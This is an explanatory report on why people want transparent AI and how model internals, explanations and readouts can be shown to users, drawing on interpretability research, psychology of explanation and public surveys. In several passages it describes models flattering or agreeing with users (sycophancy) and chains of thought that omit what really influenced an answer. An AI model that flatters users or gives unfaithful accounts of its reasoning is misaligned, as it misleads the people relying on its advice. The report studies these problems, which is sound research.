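# Why people want transparent AI models, and how the inner workings of large models can be shown to their users

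## What transparency means and what there is to see inside a model

AI transparency is the degree to which people can find out how an AI system produces its output. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) notes that researchers have no agreed definition, and distinguishes a functional understanding, of what a system can do, from a mechanistic one, of how it works. Both are hard to get for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies design the training procedure, but what the model learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody set by hand and that specialists can only partly interpret. Meanwhile, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

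Some of these people ask for advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorted 68,000 prompts from public collections and found that people increasingly treated chatbots as authorities on personal questions between 2023 and 2026. One example is "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" Suppose someone types that question, mentions a young child and some savings, and is told to stay for another year. They may wonder why. Perhaps mentioning the child changed the answer. Perhaps the model recommends caution to everyone, or gave a cautious answer because the question sounded nervous.

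### What a company could show

One option is to show this person facts about the system, such as who trained the model, on what text, how it scores on tests and where it tends to fail. Companies hold much of this back. Liao and Vaughan point out that a chatbot is also rarely just a model, since the product around it may include a search engine, filters or other models. Because these facts apply to every conversation, the person could learn from them that the model tends to agree with its users, but not whether it did so this time.

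An explanation concerns a single output, such as why a model produced *stay* rather than *quit*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most, and explanations written in ordinary sentences. A chatbot will write such sentences for anyone who asks, but they may not describe what happened inside the model.

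Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Products differ in how much of this reasoning they display. The reasoning can influence the answer because the model has it as input when computing the answer. But the model generates the reasoning in the same way as the answer, and the reasoning may omit other influences on the answer.

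Finally, the company could show readouts of the model's internals, meaning the numbers inside it. A readout is a word, score, label, diagram or sentence derived from those numbers for people to look at. For the question about the job, it might be a gauge of how strongly flattery registers in the numbers while the model writes. To judge what the gauge could mean, a person needs to know roughly what those numbers are.

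### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token gets a starting list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list in two steps. First, a component called attention adds information from the lists at earlier positions in the text, never from later ones. This is how "child", early in the question, can affect what the model computes at "job" near the end. Then a second component, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately and adds its result to the list there.

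The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model computes activations from the text somebody enters, whereas its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities, from which the software picks the next token. The model computes these probabilities at every position, even in the middle of the user's question, where the next word is already there and the chatbot has no use for the prediction. A chat window doesn't show these extra predictions. They confused the participants when Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, and an unplanned discussion of them took up much of the session.

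The software uses only the prediction at the last position to extend the text. It appends the new token and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. The system has no separate stage for working out its advice before generating the words. Whatever determined whether the model produced *stay* or *quit* happened during these runs, possibly in several places.

### Why the numbers are unreadable, and why directions help

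A large model keeps thousands of unlabeled numbers for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-405B, the biggest Llama 3.1 model, has 126 layers, so even for a ten-token question it produces well over a million numbers before the first word of its reply.

The numbers inside a model would be easier to interpret if each stood for one thing. Researchers did find some neurons, the individual units of the network, that seemed to respond to one recognisable concept. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated. A high value at such a neuron could mean any of them. A concept is also usually spread over many neurons.

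It often works better to look for a direction, which is a fixed set of weights for combining all the numbers in the list. Suppose an imaginary model has only two numbers per token, and caution corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results measures the caution in an activation. The activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The second activation contains no caution even though its first number is larger, so someone watching only that number would rank the two wrongly. Real models need thousands of multiplications instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. Adding a multiple of the direction to an activation while the model runs can also make the output more cautious, which researchers call steering.

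The idea that models represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). It also lists failures. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Another experiment found directions for relations that occur often in text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

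The results also depend heavily on which concept researchers look for. One model had learned the board game Othello from records of moves, and researchers tried to recover the position on the board from its activations. When they looked for black and white stones, accuracy was between 62% and 75%. When they looked for "my" stones and "your" stones, it reached 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, but in terms the researchers had not thought of at first. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is therefore false, and evidence for one concept in one model is weak evidence for other concepts or models. A gauge for flattery needs to be tested separately, on the model and layer it measures.

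Why neurons mix concepts is less certain. The usual explanation is superposition, the proposal that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers per activation. Directions at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a list of a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand of them. Far more will fit if they can overlap slightly. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that this can work because concepts that are seldom active can share space with little interference. There are other explanations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons would also look mixed if the directions were at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the neurons, so finding a direction does not prove superposition. Where directions do overlap, a score for one concept will also slightly reflect the concepts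 whose directions overlap with it.

### Explaining from the outside and from the inside

People have wanted programs to explain their results since at least the early 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Neural networks have no such rules to list. The field of explainable AI, which developed around them, mostly studies how inputs relate to outputs. The simplest method is to delete a word from the input and measure how much the output changes. For instance, deleting "young child" from the question about the job might make *stay* much less probable. Repeating this for every word gives each one a score, which a display can show as highlighting. Much of this work doesn't require access to the model's internals.

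Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a model's internals how it computes its outputs. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to deal with the model's internal parts and to establish causes by changing those parts and watching what happens. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) observes that some people now call almost any work with internals mechanistic. A gauge that only measures a direction would not meet Barez and colleagues' standard until somebody intervened on the direction and saw the model's behaviour change.

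Neither approach is clearly better for every purpose. Input-output methods need few resources, but different methods can explain the same prediction differently, and some produce nearly the same picture whether or not the model has learned anything. Mechanistic work can support stronger claims, but it takes a lot of time and resources, usually covers only part of a computation, and requires access to weights that many companies don't release. Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how ordinary people read such material comes from studies of input-output methods.

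### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or readout matches what the model actually computes. Suppose the chatbot writes that it recommended staying because of the child, but the person deletes the child from the question and gets the same recommendation. The explanation was plausible, which is the researchers' word for convincing to people, and a child may well be a good reason to keep a job. But the child does not seem to have affected the recommendation. One deletion cannot settle the matter, since the savings might have been enough to produce the same advice. Sun worries that persuasive but unfaithful explanations give people unjustified confidence.

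The definition is hard to turn into a measurement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. To test this, researchers show observers an answer with and without its explanation, change the question slightly, and check whether the explanation improves their predictions. An earlier paper, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), had objected that existing tests look only at outputs, and so measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the prediction test, because two models can behave identically while computing in very different ways. But someone using a model's advice to decide about a job may mostly want to know what would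 have changed that advice.

Readouts can also mislead because a model can represent something without using it. Huang and colleagues give the example of software that screens job applicants. Its activations may contain information about an applicant's gender, and a readout may report this correctly, even though the recommendation does not depend on it. A display that showed "gender" would be accurate about what is in the model but could mislead a recruiter about why the applicant was turned down.

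### Liking, trusting, understanding and relying

Even a perfectly faithful display can have separate effects on its viewers, and studies often measure one effect but draw conclusions about another.

Liking is the easiest to obtain. The person with the job question enjoys the flattery gauge and wants to keep it on, but they might feel the same about a gauge that moved at random. Pew's survey of health questions has a similar limit. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but this doesn't show how much of it was correct.

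Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. After seeing the gauge, the person feels comfortable leaving the decision to the chatbot, even though the advice may not have improved.

Understanding a system means having a correct idea of how it arrives at its output. For example, a person might predict that a model would have recommended quitting their job if they had mentioned larger savings, then try it and find that it does.

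Reliance is behaviour, such as staying in the job because the chatbot recommended it. Calibrated reliance is more demanding, because over a year of questions the person has to follow the chatbot's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions people who do not think highly of a system but have to use it anyway. Reliance can also look calibrated when it isn't. If a system is right nine times out of ten, a person who accepts everything will make the correct choice 90% of the time without ever telling good advice from bad. For this reason, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, measures both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A person who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero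 on the second.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the second rate matters. Adding explanations to AI advice raised calibrated reliance, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make participants measurably better at spotting mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

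All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral questions may not have one, and then there is no obvious way to measure whether a person's reliance on the advice is calibrated. One can still test whether the person understands what influenced the advice.

### Who is looking

People want transparency for different purposes. Developers need it to find faults in their models, and auditors need it to check those models on behalf of regulators or the public. People affected by a system, such as rejected job applicants, may never have used it but want to know what they can do about the result. Everyday users want to control what a chatbot does for them and judge how much to rely on it.

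The focus here is on everyday users, especially non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning, whatever else they know. A surgeon who asks a chatbot about a contract is a non-expert. So far, few people who build displays of model internals have designed them for non-experts. Huang and colleagues examined eleven such interfaces, of which three were for lay users. Lay users also may not want to see much of a model's internals. According to the same review, they generally prefer signs of how confident the model is, along with some context, to understanding how it works inside.

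## Psychological theory and experiments on why people seek explanations

People with little interest in a model's layers may still want to know why it gave them a particular answer. Psychologists have studied requests for explanations for decades, though mostly those that people make of each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on the subject, out of concern that computer scientists were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

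### What people get from an explanation

Fritz Heider, whom Miller calls the grandfather of this research, argued that people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. Suppose a punctual friend arrives an hour late. If the train broke down, the friend will probably be on time next week. If the friend has stopped caring about punctuality, they will probably be late again, and it makes sense to plan for that. Heider called the first kind of cause external, because it lies in the situation, and the second internal, because it lies in the person.

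On this account, people should ask mainly about things that surprise them, because their mental model failed to predict those things. Miller cites several studies suggesting that they do. Someone who expected cautious career advice from a chatbot has little reason to ask why it was cautious, so a display that is always on will often show explanations users weren't looking for.

Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation and reasoning, argues that people seek explanations mainly because explaining helps them learn. Trying to explain something makes people look for a pattern behind it, which they can then apply to new cases. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which Williams and Lombrozo asked some participants to explain why an item might belong to a category and others to describe the item carefully. Those who explained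 were more likely to discover the subtle rules that determined membership. Miller reports work by Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which trying to explain something improved people's understanding even when they got the explanation wrong.

The people who got these benefits had worked out an explanation for themselves. Chatbot users who are given a finished explanation don't do that work and may learn less.

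Bertram Malle, who studies how people explain actions, thinks people ask for explanations to find meaning when parts of what they know seem to contradict each other, and to manage their dealings with others. An explanation can create a shared view of what happened, but it can also change what someone believes, feels or does. An employee who explains a missed deadline may care more about keeping the manager's goodwill than about helping the manager understand what happened. Miller thinks the same could happen with AI. If an explanation is meant to win trust, a convincing one may work better than the true one, even though the person receiving it wanted to understand the decision.

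In *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the satisfaction of finding an explanation to sexual pleasure. She argued that evolution gave people a drive to explain things and a reward for doing it, and that this leads them to form better theories of the world whether or not they have that goal in mind. But people can feel the satisfaction without learning anything new, just as most sex does not lead to pregnancy. If Gopnik is right, people might be quite content with an explanation that doesn't help them predict anything, whereas they ought to be unhappy with it if they only wanted what Heider describes.

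### Why this answer rather than that one

The point Miller considers most important for AI is that everyday explanations are contrastive. A person who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative, which often goes unspoken, the *foil*. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question but not the second, since being hot was also a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

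Knowing the foil also makes the question easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture "spider" would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. An explanation of why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle" only has to mention that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

A person who asked a chatbot about quitting a job, and was told to stay for another year, could have any of several foils in mind, and a good explanation for one may not help with the others. Suppose the model would have recommended quitting if the question had not mentioned a child. Then the child helps explain why the model recommended staying rather than quitting, but may have nothing to do with why it recommended a year rather than six months. If a friend with a child of the same age asked the same chatbot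 and was told to quit, the child can't explain that difference either, though the friend's larger savings might. If the person asked last week in more cheerful words and got a different answer, the wording may explain the difference.

People readily imagine the question without the child. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, who showed participants two colliding balls and tracked their eyes. When participants judged what the collision had caused, they looked along the path one ball would have taken without it. A gauge that shows a high level of flattery would help explain why the model produced *stay* only if the reading were different when the model produced *quit*, and if that difference affected the output.

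The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people sometimes ask why without a foil (an alternative) in mind, because they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. Such a person might enjoy seeing the whole computation, but Miller's evidence suggests that most people would find it too much.

People also select which causes to mention. Every event has a causal history that goes back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. Their choice of causes depends on what the listener wants to know. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give five reasons why a car might be red: it reflects light of certain wavelengths, someone painted it red, nobody painted it blue, its owner likes red, and the dealer had only red cars left. The wavelengths would be the right answer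 in a physics lesson. If the owner usually prefers other colours, friends would want to hear that the dealer had only red cars left.

Besold and Uckelman conclude that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the listener act in a more informed way. It must be close to the truth but need not be strictly true. This standard is looser than faithfulness, and it may be the one people apply in daily life.

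Miller calls explanations social because choosing the right cause requires some idea of what the listener already believes. In conversation, the listener can also object or ask a further question, which isn't possible with a list of causes. Miller argues that someone given a causal chain, however accurate, still has to find the explanation in it, and that designers can't reasonably expect lay users to do this for most AI models. This objection applies directly to diagrams of a model's internal computations.

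### Comfort, control and fair treatment

People may also want explanations because uncertainty is unpleasant, even if they learn nothing from them. The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski used the term *need for closure* for the desire for a definite answer, almost any answer, instead of confusion. Someone who has lost sleep over whether to quit their job might feel relieved to read that a model's advice "reflects your family situation", even though the phrase gives them nothing they can use.

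Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm when they believed they could get an explanation of it, even if they never read one. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and report that the resulting illusion of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A "Why this answer?" button might therefore affect people who never press it.

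People care about being treated fairly, apart from what they gain by it. Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and other social psychologists study procedural justice, which is how fair people find the way an authority reached a decision, whatever they think of the decision itself. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the target was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had no say. Lind and Tyler suggest that people see how they are treated as a sign of whether the authority respects them.

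Giving reasons can also show respect. Besold and Uckelman note that people who receive an unfavorable decision from an automated system need to accept it on a personal level as well as understand it rationally. If a bank tells an applicant only that the algorithm's output was "no", it has given a reason, but Besold and Uckelman compare this to a parent telling a child "Because I said so".

It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. The bank has power over the applicant, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's advice to keep a job. Procedural justice seems a better explanation of why rejected applicants want reasons than of why everyday users do.

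### The illusion of explanatory depth

Explanations can please people for many reasons, so a person's satisfaction with one is weak evidence that they have understood something. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that people, possibly including scientists, often have one without the other.

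The evidence comes from psychological experiments by Frank Keil and others. The best known are in Rozenblit and Keil's *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, worked. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

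Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is more than general overconfidence. Warning people about the coming test reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, according to a passage quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015). Other researchers have since reported the effect in children and experts.

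One possible cause is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English uses the same words for both. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A person who uses a chatbot every day knows very well how to operate it, and could easily mistake that for knowing how it produces its answers.

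People may also mistake information they could look up for their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get, including from AI. Rozenblit and Keil saw an advantage in the illusion because it lets people stop searching for deeper causes once they know enough for their purposes. It may also lead people to stop too soon.

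The drop in ratings is easy to reproduce, but researchers disagree about what it means. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argued that people give high ratings at first because they misread the question. They may think they only need to know roughly what a zipper does. When they have to explain it, they realise the researchers meant something more demanding.

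Meyers and colleagues replicated the drop in self-rated knowledge in three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants, and also asked participants to re-rate their knowledge of things they had not explained. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Explaining zippers can't have shown them a gap in their knowledge of snow, so the usual interpretation of the effect is at least incomplete. Perhaps a failed explanation makes people feel ignorant in general.

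People also tend to give a higher rating the first time they answer a question than the second, even if nothing happens in between. In their last two experiments, Meyers and colleagues therefore included a group that explained nothing, and explaining still lowered the other participants' ratings. How much of the drop is a correction remains uncertain, because the ratings measure how well people think they understand something, and a lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

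### Irrelevant science in explanations

People also have trouble judging explanations written by others. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave participants descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others, which merely repeats the finding. Some versions also stated that brain scans traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, but this added nothing to the explanation.

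Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* that the raters were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but the irrelevant neuroscience led novices and students to rate bad explanations higher. It didn't impress the experts, who rated good explanations lower when the neuroscience was included.

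The neuroscience also made the explanations longer, and people tend to prefer long explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with 322 participants and found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying. In a second study, 255 people compared good and bad explanations. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

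Replications have mostly found the effect, but it is modest and depends on the material. Väth and colleagues had 887 students in a university lecture from 2008 to 2022 rate explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied so much between classes that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

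The researchers then ran an online study with 430 people and all 18 of the original findings. This time irrelevant neuroscience did raise ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the original study, it did not help bad explanations more than good ones. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants also found a mild effect among laypeople.

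More worryingly, people in the online study rated bad explanations slightly better than neutral, even though these explanations only restated what they were supposed to explain. On a scale from −3 to 3, the bad explanations averaged 0.20 and the good ones 0.89.

This may not be unique to neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested explanations from several sciences and found that people preferred those that referred to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, even when this reductive information was logically irrelevant. Ammerman, reporting on the study for the University of Pennsylvania, describes this as a preference for details from more reductive fields, which for psychology would be neuroscience. Participants who knew more about science were better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

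Later work did not support the idea that brain scans are especially persuasive. Many people had drawn that conclusion after McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that images of the brain made scientific reasoning more convincing. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little empirical support for it, and *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several other studies that failed to replicate the 2008 result. If a display of a model's internals persuades people too easily, this may be more because of the information it gives about the mechanism than because it looks scientific.

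### Human and algorithmic decisions

Human decisions are often as opaque as software's. Judges, recruiters and doctors frequently don't explain how they reach their conclusions, and people rarely object. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suspected that people overestimate how well they understand other people.

Each of the three experiments had about 400 participants. Every participant read about one kind of decision, made either by a person or by an algorithm, and rated their understanding of the process on a scale from 1 to 7. Half gave their rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail. The average ratings were as follows.

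| Decision | Decision-maker | Rated without explaining | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant will reoffend | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Screening of video interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from medical images | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Among people who had explained nothing, ratings of understanding were 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for the human than for the algorithm. Among those who had tried to explain, the gap was 0.2 to 0.8 points. Each participant gave only one rating, so the result can't be due to a tendency to give lower ratings the second time.

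Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises because people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that other humans decide similarly. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that they are very bad at it. After trying to explain the judge's method, the first group lowered their ratings by 1.38 points and the second by 0.48. Participants' beliefs about the task made no significant difference to how they rated the algorithm. In another experiment, ratings for a radiologist fell by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 when participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist.

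In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found much the same in medicine, in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants overestimated how well they understood human medical decisions, which led them to believe they understood human doctors better than algorithms. The researchers argue that this illusion also makes people reluctant to use medical AI.

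Neither result shows that people understand humans and algorithms equally badly, because Bonezzi and colleagues did not check participants' explanations against how judges or recruiters decide. Even after giving their explanations, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. They may have been right, since most adults have been to a job interview and know something about what makes a good impression.

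The same researchers found that people demand more explanation from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describe three further experiments, with about 200 participants each, on whether a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information. Average demand on the 7-point scale was 5.79 for a sentencing algorithm versus 5.17 for a judge, 5.66 for a hiring algorithm versus 4.73 for a recruiter, and 5.77 for a diagnostic algorithm versus 5.43 for a radiologist.

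The scores for humans are high as well, so people asked humans for most of what they asked of the algorithms, though some philosophers would still call this a double standard. Where people asked more of the algorithms, it may be partly because they noticed that the algorithm was opaque but not that the judge was too.

### What to expect from a display of internals

A display of a model's internals has several of the features that made explanations satisfying in these experiments. It refers to small parts and basic processes, as the irrelevant details in the study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor did. It also often names what it shows, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews research finding that people prefer explanations that label a phenomenon, even when the label is empty. Users also know they can look at the display whenever they want, and in the experiments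 by Ostinelli and colleagues, knowing this was enough to give people a sense of understanding.

Such a display may therefore satisfy people without informing them, as an empty explanation from an AI system might. Someone who sees the flattery gauge stay low may stop wondering about the advice to keep the job, even though they know no more than before about what would have changed it.

This prediction could be wrong. None of these experiments used a display of model internals. The neuroscience in them was deliberately irrelevant, whereas a readout can contain relevant information. People also initially rated their understanding of algorithms fairly low, so they may be more sceptical of a display than of their own knowledge of zippers. A chatbot's user can also change the question and see what happens to both the gauge and the answer, while people reading a printed explanation of the curse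 of knowledge could not test it this way.

Researchers need trials to settle this question. They could compare a working gauge with one that moves at random, and ask people both to rate their understanding of the model and to predict its advice on slightly changed questions. If the working gauge raises the ratings but doesn't improve the predictions, it satisfies people's wish for an explanation without helping them understand the model.

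## Surveys and interviews on what people want from AI

Pollsters often ask people about transparency in AI, but wanting transparency can mean different things. For example, a patient may want to know whether software read their scan but not care how it did so.

### Being told that AI is involved

Most people want to know when a company or professional uses AI in dealing with them. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them if AI is used in their care. More respondents wanted to know if a provider used AI to make a diagnosis (81%) than if the office used it to schedule appointments (56%).

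The figures are similar in other areas. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covered 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. For financial services, 74% strongly agreed and 18% somewhat agreed with the statement "I want companies to tell me if AI is involved". In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people, 73.7% said political campaigns should always disclose when they use AI to write messages.

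A company can satisfy the wish for disclosure with one sentence on a form, and anyone who opens a chatbot already knows it is AI. Disclosure also doesn't tell people much. Only 16% of the Pew respondents said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care. Of those, 22% thought they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it, while 32% thought they understood not too well or not at all.

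### Being told how it reached a result

*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. It asked what would make them more comfortable with AI and let them choose several answers. Of the respondents, 61% chose information on how AI systems had made decisions about them. More chose a procedure for appealing decisions (65%) or laws and regulations (72%).

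The same respondents picked their concerns about particular technologies from lists. Lack of transparency in decision-making was one of the three most common concerns about driverless cars (57%), software that assesses loans or welfare claims (54% each) and software that looks for cancer in scans (41%). It was not among the top three for large language models, which were people losing their problem-solving skills (66%), biased content (50%) and harmful content (47%). People may mind a lack of transparency less in a chatbot than in a system that decides whether they get a loan, but the comparison is rough because the lists differed between technologies.

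Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Only 24.5% agreed, at least somewhat, that generative AI systems "are transparent about how they produce content", while 46.3% disagreed. When respondents chose five principles to guide AI research and development, transparency, safety and accountability were among the most popular. But few people would object to transparency in general, and designers can't tell from this result what to put on the screen.

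Consumer Reports asked respondents to imagine that a lender had turned down their loan application. They chose what they would want to know if the lender had used AI, and what they would want to know if only people had been involved.

| Information wanted after a loan denial | Decision made using AI | Decision made by people |
|---|---|---|
| All factors and how much each mattered | 63% | 61% |
| A more specific reason, such as three late payments | 49% | 50% |
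| What to do differently to get approved next time | 48% | 50% |
| Why each factor is considered a risk | 43% | 39% |
| The specific data or rules used | 42% | 39% |
| A basic reason, such as too much existing debt | 35% | 37% |
| Just the decision | 5% | 6% |

Survey respondents wanted almost the same information in both cases, although participants in the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues demanded somewhat more explanation from algorithms than from humans. Each survey respondent answered both questions, which may have encouraged matching answers.

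Many respondents chose the full list, perhaps because they could tick as many boxes as they liked and didn't have to read it. Its popularity therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Miller's view that people prefer a few well-chosen causes. About half also wanted to know what to do differently, which is a contrastive explanation because it compares the refusal with an approval.

Explanations were less popular when compared with other protections. Consumer Reports asked what would make people more comfortable with AI agents that make financial decisions for them. "Getting a clear explanation" of the agent's decision came seventh out of eleven measures, with 38%. The most popular were being able to reach a human who could stop the agent (47%), approving each action in advance (45%) and full reimbursement for mistakes (44%). But if an AI error harmed them, 47% wanted a clear and detailed explanation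 of what went wrong, about as many as wanted a human to review the decision (48%). This fits the evidence that people mostly look for explanations when something surprises them.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

None of these questions required people to give anything up for an explanation. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of 2,475 people in the US and UK, run between 2019 and 2021, and the last two did require such a trade-off. The researchers told participants that an AI is explainable if its decisions can be explained in non-technical terms.

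In the first study, 170 Americans each read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was for the AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. This matters for chatbots because much of what they do is give advice.

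The researchers repeated the study with 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK, chosen to match each population in age, sex and ethnicity. This time they wrote "understandable" instead of "explainable", and the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, people rated understandability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher when the AI distributed something scarce.

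Almost all the uses that involved scarce resources were also high-stakes, so the next study varied the two separately. Each of 84 Americans rated four versions of five situations. In one situation, an AI decided who would get a flu vaccine; the flu could be mild or deadly, and the vaccine plentiful or very limited. High stakes raised the ratings by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

To test whether people want explanations mainly as protection against unreliable systems, the researchers asked 261 people about AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Explanations seemed only slightly less important for the more accurate models, and the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy.

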